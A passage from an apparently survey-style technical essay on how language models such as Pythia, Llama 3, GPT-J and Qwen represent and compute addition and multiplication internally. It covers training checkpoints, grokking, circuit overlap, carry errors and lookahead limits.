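The causation could also be reversed. A model that gets 8% of small additions right may have no working mechanism for addition, in which case its MLPs would have nothing distinctive to write. The two models also differ in size by a factor of 13 and in their training data. Zhou and colleagues found different roles for attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL after training it to add, so its design does not prevent such a division.

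The method also misses information that the output matrix can't yet turn into a word or number. In 64% of the additions, only one of the two operands ever became GPT-NeoX's top prediction, although the model needs both to find the answer. The researchers infer that the other operand is present in a form that is harder to detect. GPT-2 XL could also contain information that the method misses for this reason.

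This comparison is therefore evidence about how a model that can add differs from one that can't. It isn't direct evidence about extension or replacement, because a model must already have a mechanism for a better one to extend or replace.

### Comparisons that would isolate size

The Pythia family is better suited to the question because Biderman and colleagues trained its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order and with largely the same design. They built the family for studies of this kind and found at least one change that depends on size. Partway through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text, while smaller models mostly did not.

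Comparing models within the Pythia or Llama 3 family keeps most other things constant, but neither family covers the range from poor to good addition. Even the larger Pythia models are weak at arithmetic. The 6.9B model solves 30% of additions up to 300, and the largest model is less than twice its size. Both models in the Llama 3 pair add almost perfectly.

Naganna and colleagues examined Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The neurons used for symbols, word problems and code had more consistent labels in the larger models, which looks like a gradual refinement of one mechanism. But the models are not independent, because Meta made the two smaller ones by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training the result partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. The smaller models may therefore have inherited the 8B model's mechanism, and any differences may come from damage done by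 the removal.

GPT-NeoX-20B could extend the Pythia series to a larger size. It has the same tokenizer and training data, the Pile, and solves 79% of large additions. Researchers could look for the helix of the sum and the heuristic neurons in Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B and in GPT-NeoX, using only problems that all four models solve. If the same circles and groups of neurons became more precise with size, that would be evidence that larger models extend the smaller models' method. If the helix of the sum appeared only in the larger models, though the smaller ones got the same answers, that would be evidence that larger models replace the method.

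## Whether learning more replaces a mechanism or builds on it

Researchers can also compare a model with its earlier checkpoints, which are copies that its developers save partway through training. Two checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B have the same size, design and tokenizer, and differ only in how much text they have learned from. If the later one is better at addition, researchers can ask whether it still uses the earlier one's mechanism.

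### Thirteen checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B

Biderman and colleagues saved a checkpoint of each Pythia model every 1,000 training steps (about 2.1 billion tokens). Nikankin and colleagues examined 13 checkpoints of the 6.9B model, from step 23,000 (about 48 billion tokens) to the final step, 143,000 (300 billion). They wanted to know whether heuristic neurons had produced the model's arithmetic answers throughout training or had replaced an earlier mechanism.

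The researchers took the labelled neurons of the finished model and checked whether they had the same labels at earlier checkpoints. The share that matched rose gradually over training. To find out what produced the answers earlier in training, they also measured the faithfulness of the arithmetic circuit twice at each checkpoint, once with all the neurons that had a heuristic label at that point and once with only those that the checkpoint shared with the finished model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of what the heuristics contributed, so the neurons that later dropped out of the set mattered much less.

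Nikankin and colleagues repeated their ablation experiment at all 13 checkpoints, using 50 correctly answered prompts for each operation. Removing 25 matching heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. They conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily and did not replace another one.

The 79% figure is the best evidence that the model builds on its existing mechanism, and it may understate how much of that mechanism is kept. If one neuron stops detecting results that end in 8 and another starts, the comparison counts this as a change, although the model still uses the same rule. The ablation result is weaker evidence, because the labelling procedure favours neurons that support the right answer. The labels also can't distinguish a strict rule from a wave, so they might not reveal a change from one to the other.

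Pythia's behaviour did change during this period. Biderman and colleagues found that the larger models became better on common terms after step 65,000, in tests that included adding and multiplying a number from 0 to 99 and one from 1 to 50. For multiplication, the gap in performance between the most and least common tenth of numbers widened as training continued. Nikankin and colleagues describe only gradual change in the neurons over the same period, which suggests that a model's pattern of successes can shift without a new mechanism. The comparison is imperfect, because Biderman and colleagues tested versions of the models trained on text without near-duplicates.

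The main limit of the series is that it starts at step 23,000, which Nikankin and colleagues chose because it was the earliest checkpoint they examined that did arithmetic well. It therefore omits the first 16% of training, including the whole period in which the model learned to calculate. If Pythia had used one method at step 5,000 and another by step 20,000, the series would not show the change. The last model in the series still gets most additions up to 300 wrong, so the series also doesn't cover the change from poor to reliable addition.

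### Heads that change while the method stays

A wider study of Pythia separates changes in a model's parts from changes in its method. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured performance in models of up to 12 billion. In four simple tasks, the model had to choose the right pronoun for a name, make a verb agree with its subject, work out which of two people receives something, or complete a span of years with a later year. None of these tasks requires a sum, although the last involves comparing numbers.

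At each checkpoint, researchers ran an automatic search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Models of different sizes developed the important attention heads after training on similar amounts of text. For example, the heads that copy names to the output developed after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

Some individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11. It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant.

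To test whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues took a closer look at the task with two people. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Early heads detect that John's name has occurred twice. Middle heads use this to steer later heads away from John, and the later heads copy Mary's name to the output. For each of these steps, the researchers computed

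$$\text{importance}=\frac{\text{effect of removing the expected heads}}{\text{effect of removing everything that could affect this step}}$$

The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable through training, with no sharp shifts when individual heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of early head that the others used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task), whose parts tended to change less over time.

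This is what extension would look like, with more parts carrying out the same steps. It also means a neuron's disappearance from Pythia's arithmetic circuit doesn't by itself indicate a new mechanism. But the evidence has the same gap as the arithmetic study, because Tigges and colleagues computed the ratios only after all the types of head had appeared. They also tested the stability of the method on just one task, in which attention heads carry out the essential steps, whereas the disputed step in arithmetic takes place in the MLPs. They warn that tasks too hard for small models may allow a greater variety of algorithms and show different trends.

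### From memorised sums to a general method

The clearest case of replacement comes from the small networks in which researchers first found the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830, and trained on all of these pairs at each of 40,000 steps.

The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but still failed on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy alone can't show when the general method began to form, even though the sharp rise looks like a sudden discovery.

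Nanda and colleagues therefore used what they knew about the finished network, which adds on five circles. They rewrote its logits as a sum of waves and separated the five circles' waves from the rest, which gave them two measures for every stage of training. The restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five circles' waves. The excluded loss is its error on the training sums when its output lacks only those waves. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread over all the waves and survive the removal of a few.

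The two measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Error on training sums | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Error on unseen sums | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |
| Error with only the five circles | stays high | begins to fall | continues to fall |
| Error on training sums without the five circles | falls | rises | levels off |

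In the memorisation phase, the network learns the training sums just as well when the five circles are missing from its output, so it isn't using them. During circuit formation, it depends on the circles more and more, though its accuracy hardly changes on the training sums or the unseen ones. The replacement is therefore well under way before it shows in the answers. In the cleanup phase, the network loses the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method on unseen sums.

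The training sums alone gave the network little reason to change, since it already answered them correctly. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(u+\lambda w)$$

Here $w$ is a parameter, $u$ is the adjustment that reduces the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate (0.001) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay (1). A parameter that doesn't help reduce the error loses 0.1% of its value per step and halves in about 700 steps. The circular method needs smaller parameters than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. The change took much longer with weaker decay, and it did not happen without decay or some other form of regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions).

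*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes later work by Varma and colleagues that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. They correctly predicted from this account that a network can lose the general method after learning it if training continues on far fewer examples, because memorising a short list takes only small parameters.

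Nanda and colleagues' network therefore became more capable by replacing its mechanism. The replacement was gradual, with the circles growing steadily for 8,000 steps while memorised answers were still in the network. Pythia's gradual accumulation of its final neurons would therefore look much the same whether those neurons extended an earlier mechanism or slowly replaced it.

The 79% figure is more useful for telling the two apart. At the end of the memorisation phase, the small network's final mechanism contributed almost nothing to its correct answers. In Pythia, the neurons of the final mechanism accounted for most of the heuristics' effect, on average across the checkpoints. If Pythia ever had a phase like memorisation, that phase was probably over by the time the model could calculate well.

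### How ordinary training differs

Several conditions that produced the replacement are absent or much weaker when a language model learns from ordinary text. One is repetition. By the end of the cleanup phase, the small network had trained on each of its 3,830 sums 14,000 times. Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 334 billion, which is less than one full pass. Memorising a sum only helps if it comes up again. Common sums such as 2 + 2 do, but 226 + 68 may appear only once, and a method that works for new sums reduces the model's error immediately.

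The amount of data matters for the same reason. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the possible pairs, the errors on training sums and unseen sums fell together, and the long delay disappeared. Developers of language models also use weight decay, but usually much less than in this experiment, and other factors also favour a general method.

The number code also develops differently. Fu and colleagues tracked it as their models trained on ordinary text, and found that waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 grew smoothly from the start and that probe scores for those periods also rose smoothly. They contrast this with grokking and suggest that a model trained on numbers in constantly new contexts has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

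When their networks were trained only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits, accuracy on training sums and on unseen sums improved together. With numbers below 1,000, even the networks that failed on unseen sums answered all the training sums correctly. A network trained only on short sums can therefore end up memorising them.

These results make a long phase of pure memorisation unlikely in Pythia or Llama, though they don't exclude other replacements. The smooth growth of the code shows how the models came to represent numbers, but a model could still change how it combines two of them. The difference between pretraining and grokking also doesn't show whether a more exact algorithm could later replace a set of heuristics that already works for many unseen sums.

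### Early strategies that models abandon

Language models sometimes change their approach to a task while they learn from ordinary text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could choose the country that its training text mentions more often (France), always choose the first or the last country in the question, or compare the areas and choose Brazil.

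The researchers used a simple statistical model to predict a language model's choices from these three factors, then measured how much worse the predictions became without each one. In a model with 163 million parameters, frequency was the best predictor at about step 200 but had lost most of its importance by step 1,000. Position then became the best predictor, and the true areas began to matter from about step 2,500.

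This sequence depended on the training data. The small models needed example comparisons to learn the task, and the sequence occurred when these examples made up 0.1% of the text. With 0.01% or none, the models kept relying on position. With 1%, they went directly from relying on frequency to comparing correctly. When the researchers made all countries about equally common in the text, the frequency phase nearly disappeared.

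Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added examples. Not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

An analysis of the Pythia series could have missed this kind of change, because it happens before the model can do the task. Early in training, a Pythia model might have answered "226 - 68 =" with a common number such as 100. But abandoning a guess is different from replacing one working method of subtraction with another. The evidence also comes from the models' choices rather than their internals, so it can't show what happened to the components behind the early strategies. In the small models, the preference for common names weakened but never vanished, which suggests that the new method partly formed on top of the old one.

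OLMo 2 could also help fill the gap in the arithmetic evidence. The 7B model adds accurately, and its developers have published checkpoints from the first thousand steps onwards. These checkpoints therefore cover the whole range from guessing to reliable addition in a single run, which the Pythia checkpoints do not.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

To judge whether learning more has replaced a mechanism, we need a way to tell whether two circuits are really different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting the components they share can be badly misleading.

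The researchers studied a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four levels of frequency and a mixed set. For each model and condition, they drew three samples of words and ran an automatic circuit search on each, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit is a list of connections between attention heads and MLPs.

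The researchers measured the overlap between circuits as Nikankin and colleagues did for neurons, dividing the number of shared connections by the number in the two lists combined. In the 1.4B model, the average overlap between circuits for different word frequencies was only 0.37. Most of the apparent difference in how the model copies rare and common words came from the search, which has to choose among several connections that could do the same job. When the researchers repeated the search with new words of the same frequency, the overlap was still only 0.39.

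Tests of what the circuits do gave a very different picture:

- Connections that the search had found for only one word frequency helped with the other frequencies almost as much. In the 1.4B model, the benefit elsewhere was 97% of the benefit on the original words.
- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictest shared core had lost, in all models above 70 million parameters.
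- When the researchers swapped the vector at the last position between a prompt with rare words and one with common words, the output followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time in these models.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

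The overlap was 0.37 in a model with one shared mechanism and 0.21 in a different model with two separate ones. These values aren't directly comparable, but they show that an overlap is hard to interpret without a test of function.

Comparing only the lists of connections is more misleading for larger models. Their connections carried over better from one condition to another, even though the share that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest. The lists alone would have suggested that larger models develop separate mechanisms for different words.

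Several comparisons in arithmetic rely on similar lists. For example, GPT-J's longer list of attention heads for addition doesn't show that it moves numbers differently from Llama 3 8B. The same caution applies to Nikankin and colleagues' count of final neurons that had the same label earlier in training. Their 79% figure is more reliable because it measures how well the final model's neurons work at an earlier checkpoint.

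Shared components can also be misleading. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five conditions in two ways. One test kept only those connections, and the other kept every outgoing connection from the same heads and MLPs. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test. A component sends its output along many routes, so a list of heads can make an incomplete explanation look complete. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits mainly by their heads, and Bayat Makou and colleagues note that this comparison didn't test whether the changes in components made any functional difference.

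However, the new study doesn't settle the question for arithmetic. It varied the words rather than the stage of training, and a smaller replication covered only subject-verb agreement. It also treated each MLP as a single unit, so it would not distinguish two ways of adding that used the same MLPs and connections but different neurons inside the MLPs.

### From one training run to a stronger model

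The case that learning builds on an existing mechanism is strongest when a stronger model is trained from a weaker one. Training changes a network in many small steps, each starting from the current weights. Neurons that help produce the right answer tend to persist, because changing them would increase the error. We should therefore expect a model that can already add to keep much of its mechanism when it is trained further on similar text. But Nanda and colleagues' network lost its first solution after keeping it for thousands of steps.

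This reasoning doesn't apply to two models trained separately. Llama 3 8B started from its own random parameters, so it had none of Pythia's neurons to keep or discard. If the two models add in the same way, it must be because similar text and designs lead networks to similar solutions. Tigges and colleagues' comparison of model sizes supports this for one language task within one family. But toy networks learned Clock or Pizza depending on their attention and width, which is evidence that modest changes in design can lead to a different solution.

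The checkpoints that Nikankin and colleagues studied also cover a limited range of ability. The amount of training text grew about sixfold between the first and the last. Llama 3 8B trained on about 50 times as much text as the finished Pythia and adds far more accurately. A mechanism could easily persist through the first increase and still be replaced during the second.

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models learn simple heuristics early, reinforce them, and may come to depend on them too much. They think better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and design. They also found heuristic neurons in Llama 3, which has high accuracy. This could be evidence against their view, but Llama 3 could equally well be an example of the changes they recommend, because its training and design both differ from Pythia's.

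A stronger model may also contain both an old mechanism and a new one. During circuit formation, the small network could use memorised answers and circles at the same time, and the change was not visible in its accuracy. A language model that adds well could likewise combine rough heuristics learned early in training with a more exact method learned later. Finding heuristic neurons in such a model would show that part of the earlier mechanism remained, but not how much those neurons contributed to the model's improvement.

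## Whether the mechanism carries over to longer numbers and multiplication

Researchers found both the Clock and the heuristic neurons by studying short calculations in which each number fits in one token. A general algorithm should extend to longer numbers, but rules learned from short ones may not, so a model's errors on harder calculations are evidence about its mechanism. In all the tests below, the models answered without writing out any steps, although an answer of several tokens takes several forward passes.

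### Why GPT-J misses by ten

Even on sums of two-digit numbers, most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no link between the answers that were 10 too low and lost carries, and their sample was large enough to make this informative. GPT-J got about 1,950 sums wrong and gave a number for just over half of them. Nearly half of these numbers, roughly 450, were 10 too low. If lost carries had caused most of these errors, most of those 450 or so sums would have involved a carry, compared with 45% of all sums.

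Kantamneni and Tegmark think the mistakes arise when the model converts the code of the sum into an answer, and the logits support this view. When they applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's logits for the numbers from 0 to 198, the strongest wave most often had a period of 10. A wave that peaks at 95 also peaks at 85 and 105, so it raises the logits for these numbers too, and a small disturbance can give one of them the highest logit. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the model answers 85 more often than 105.

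The Clock account predicts errors of ten for this reason. A bag of heuristics would make the same errors if its rules about last digits were stronger than its rules about ranges, but that account doesn't require them to be stronger. Sums of three-digit numbers would be a better test of the two accounts. If GPT-J relied mainly on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, errors of exactly 100 should become common, but neurons that detect ranges should prevent them.

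### Carries within a single token

A model that adds on circles doesn't need to carry within a token, because when it adds 37 and 58, the circle of period 100 already includes the ten from 7 + 8. A model that handles each digit separately would need some way to carry that ten to the tens digit.

*Modular Arithmetic* tested this by replacing the activations of groups of neurons on one problem with their activations on another. It assigned a neuron to the units circuit, for example, if the neuron's activation reliably distinguished pairs of units digits such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 2. In Llama 3 8B, these circuits include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The researchers then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of its units circuit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how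 often such swaps produced exactly the intended number in additions without carries.

| Digit swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

The 70B model has the same kind of circuits as the 8B model, but the swaps worked about half as often. The larger model may spread each digit over more neurons, or the method may select its neurons less well.

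In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the new units digits came from a sum with a carry. For example, replacing the units circuit in 347 + 231 = 578 with the one from 347 + 415 = 762 could give 572 if only the last digit changes, or 582 if the carry is also added. In such tests, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more, so the neurons that set the last digit don't seem to pass on the carry.

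This result doesn't fit a simple version of the helix. If the swap had changed only the circles for the last digit, 582 should have been slightly more likely than 572, because 78 is four steps from 82 and six from 72 on the circle of period 100. But the swap affects so many neurons that it probably changes more than those circles, so it isn't a clean test of the Clock.

### Carries between tokens

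A model that adds longer numbers has to handle carrying. Llama 3 splits 482,361 + 215,739 into groups of three digits and writes the answer from left to right. The first group of the answer should be 698, not 697, because 361 + 739 is more than 1,000. The model has to work out this carry before it writes any of the lower digits. A model that writes one digit at a time has to do the same at almost every digit.

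Circles of the usual periods can't supply the carry because they record an angle but not the number of full turns. For example, 100 and 1,100 share a position on every circle whose period divides 1,000. If a model adds by the Clock, the carry must come from the line or from a long wave, which represent size less precisely. Mistakes should then be most common when the lower digits add up to close to the amount that triggers a carry. The heuristics account is less definite about where mistakes should occur. Rules such as "the lower groups add up to more than 1,000" could supply the carry, and the model would fail wherever it had not learned suitable rules.

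Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, examined this problem in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, and in Llama 3 8B. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, linear probes could read that digit accurately from the last position. The probes were less accurate on the second digit and identified the third less than 24% of the time.

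The researchers concluded that the models look only one column ahead. If $t$ is the sum of the digits in the next column and $c_{max}$ is the largest carry that could enter that column, then the carry out of it is one of two values:

$$c\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

The carry is certain if the two values agree; otherwise the model has to guess. With only two numbers to add, $c_{max}$ is 1, so the values differ only when $t$ is 9. In 138 + 264, for instance, the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether 8 + 4 carries.

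Mistral and Gemma had trouble in exactly these cases. Baeumel and colleagues tested them on five sets of 100 additions with different kinds of carry. The models often got the first digit wrong in the two sets where the middle digits add up to 9, and did well in the other three. *Modular Arithmetic* later found something similar inside Gemma 2 9B. Just before the model outputs the hundreds digit, it has a large circuit for hundreds, one for tens that shrinks drastically after layer 31, and none for units.

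Llama 3 8B has the same weakness at the boundary between its groups of three digits. It handled sums such as 111,721 + 111,435, in which the carry comes directly from the hundreds digits, 7 and 4. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first group dropped sharply on sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens. Llama adds three-digit numbers reliably on their own, but it doesn't seem to compute the carry into the first group by adding the second groups in full.

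Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that looking one column ahead should give the right first digit in 97.4% of additions of two numbers. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. However, the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common, which makes the match less convincing. The most common sum is 9, which accounts for 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. If the digits are evenly distributed, a model that looks one column ahead and guesses when that column sums to 9 should be right about 95% of the time. Gemma did better than that, so it probably has some information about the last column.

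### A noisy estimate of the carry

A model that estimates the size of all the lower digits together would fail on many of the same sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed this mechanism in *The Shape of Addition* after studying how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes one digit at a time, and the researchers stopped each answer at its first error so that one mistake could not cause another. At the fifth digit, which they examined most closely, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one.

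The researchers define a quantity called the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, it is

$$\Phi=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_j}{10^{j}}$$

and the correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 17 and 23 and are the only ones left, $\Phi$ is 1.7 + 0.23 = 1.93 and the carry is 1, although a slightly higher estimate would make it 2. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a random error and rounds the estimate down. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of a wrong carry is

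$$P(\text{error})=Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than $z$. Errors should be frequent when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. Qwen's off-by-one errors followed this pattern. The best-fitting curve had a $\sigma$ of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

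The two explanations predict different error rates when the next column adds up to 9. The table shows the results of Wen and colleagues' formula, with $\sigma$ set to 0.05, for the first digit of a three-digit sum of two numbers.

| Sum of the units digits | Carry potential | Wrong carry, noisy estimate | Wrong carry, one-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 16% | 50% |
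| 9 | 0.99 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 16% | 50% |

Researchers could easily check this by sorting Gemma's or Mistral's errors by the sum of the units digits. A noisy estimate would also explain why Gemma does better than guessing.

Two other experiments suggest that the model is most likely to go wrong on the carry. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the current column's sum from Qwen's final layer, and another to read the carry potential. Combining the first probe's output with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, while combining the second probe's output with the true column sum gave it only 90.5% of the time. The researchers also shifted vectors in the direction that separates lower carries from higher ones. In the four examples they describe, the two errors close to a boundary changed to another digit after a smaller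 shift than the two correct answers did.

These results fit the Clock account's prediction that the model finds the last digit of each column's sum precisely but has only a rough measure of the sum's size to determine the carry. They don't rule out heuristics, because many range detectors with slightly different limits could together produce the same smooth error curve. They also don't show that Qwen adds on circles. Wen and colleagues point out that the digits 0 and 9 are far apart in the final layer, whereas they would be neighbours on a circle of period 10. But that layer prepares the output, so earlier layers could still use circles.

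### Whether larger models make the same errors later

Adding more numbers makes Qwen3-4B's estimates of the carry less precise. The fitted $\sigma$ rises from about 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. If larger models use the same method with less noise, they should make the same kind of errors but only on harder sums.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence for this. Qwen3-8B showed the same error pattern on sums of three twelve-digit numbers, again with a $\sigma$ of about 0.05. They infer that the larger model is more precise, because longer numbers should be harder, but they don't report both models' noise levels on numbers of the same length. Gemma 3 4B, from a different family, also showed the pattern on ten-digit numbers, with a $\sigma$ of about 0.07. Levy and Geva's work also offers some support, since they found that GPT-4o's errors when adding 15 numbers were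 similar to Llama 3 8B's when adding seven.

The pattern may also disappear with enough training. Wen and colleagues studied small transformers trained only on addition. A partly trained one made errors mainly near the boundaries, as Qwen does, and its vectors formed continuous bridges between neighbouring digits. In a fully trained one, the digits formed more separate clusters. So training seems to improve precision without changing the type of error, but these networks are very different from language models.

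Some failures on longer sums don't involve carrying. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers, although each number fitted in one token. In 62% of these problems, at most one of the three numbers ever became the top prediction after an attention block. The researchers suggest that too little of the input reaches the last position, which would be a failure of attention rather than of the method of adding. This evidence is weak, because the same test often missed an operand in problems with two numbers, which the model usually solved. Still, GPT-NeoX-20B failed at a task that the smaller Llama 3 8B does well, so size alone doesn't determine which sums a model can solve.

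There is no such comparison for lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues did not test models of around 70 billion parameters, and they say larger models might look further ahead.

### Why multiplication needs another method

The Clock algorithm doesn't explain how a model could multiply. Adding $b$ to $a$ means turning once by the angle of $b$, but multiplying them would mean making $b$ turns, each by the angle of $a$. A model could use the same circular representation of numbers for both operations, but it would need a different procedure to combine them. To cover multiplication, the heuristics account needs only different rules of the same kind.

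Multiplying long numbers also involves more intermediate results. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, column $k$ of a long multiplication adds up to

$$r_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i\,b_j$$

before any carry. Two three-digit numbers require nine such products. The carries are larger too. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 162, receives 8 from the units and passes 17 on to the next column. In a sum of three numbers, the carry is never more than 2.

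In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three by four. They found that Wen and colleagues' explanation does not carry over to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers. The best-fitting curve predicted the error rate worse than a flat line would ($R^2$ of −1.74). Problems with more carries were generally harder, but a noisy carry alone doesn't explain the errors. The researchers suggest that errors in the partial products and in their sum are too mixed together to show a simple pattern.

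Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. A wrong digit chosen at random would match only about 44% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. The table compares the five models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits of the right parity | Correct answers |
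|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

In the leading digits of long products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were instead off by one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column), which looks more like a problem with carries. Its wrong answers were usually close, missing by 1.1% on average.

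Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more reliably than exact digits, in line with the circular code. However, a number's parity depends only on its last digit, while the parity of its tens digit, combined with the last digit, determines the remainder after division by 20. For example, 34, 54 and 74 all have an odd tens digit and leave a remainder of 14. The relevant wave would therefore need a period of 20, or of 4 if combined with the circles for the last digit, rather than 2.

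A model could find such a remainder without calculating the exact product, because the remainder of $ab$ after division by 20 depends only on the remainders of $a$ and $b$. A circular code would make these remainders available, but so would modulo heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. The errors are therefore not evidence for one account over the other. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the models' answers and did not test their explanation by changing anything inside the models.

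Qwen3.5-2B was less accurate than the 0.8B model, yet its errors preserved parity much more often, which also doesn't fit the idea that a larger model makes the same errors later. Llama 3.2 3B shows no such parity effect. This is surprising because Meta derived it from Llama 3.1 8B, in which Feucht and colleagues found a circle of period 20. The 3B model's low accuracy may hide the effect, or the model may not use that circle when it multiplies.

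*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared the shapes of intermediate results in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama. In multiplication, a ribbon was the best of the tested shapes for the carry in all three models. For the product of two digits, the best shape was a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in GPT-J and Pythia but a ribbon in Llama. The models split the same way on the units and tens digits of sums. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that the helix of the sum fits Llama less well than the two older models. The shapes don't show how the models calculate, and the analysis used the vectors without preprocessing.

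A network can learn to multiply long numbers without writing out steps if its training helps it keep track of intermediate results. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small transformer with written steps, then gradually removed them. It learned to multiply four-digit numbers, while ordinary training on the answers alone failed. This network represented digits with waves, in a code similar to the one language models use for addition. Unlike the Clock, it also used attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later. Ordinary training also succeeded once the researchers added a second task, predicting the running sum of these products.
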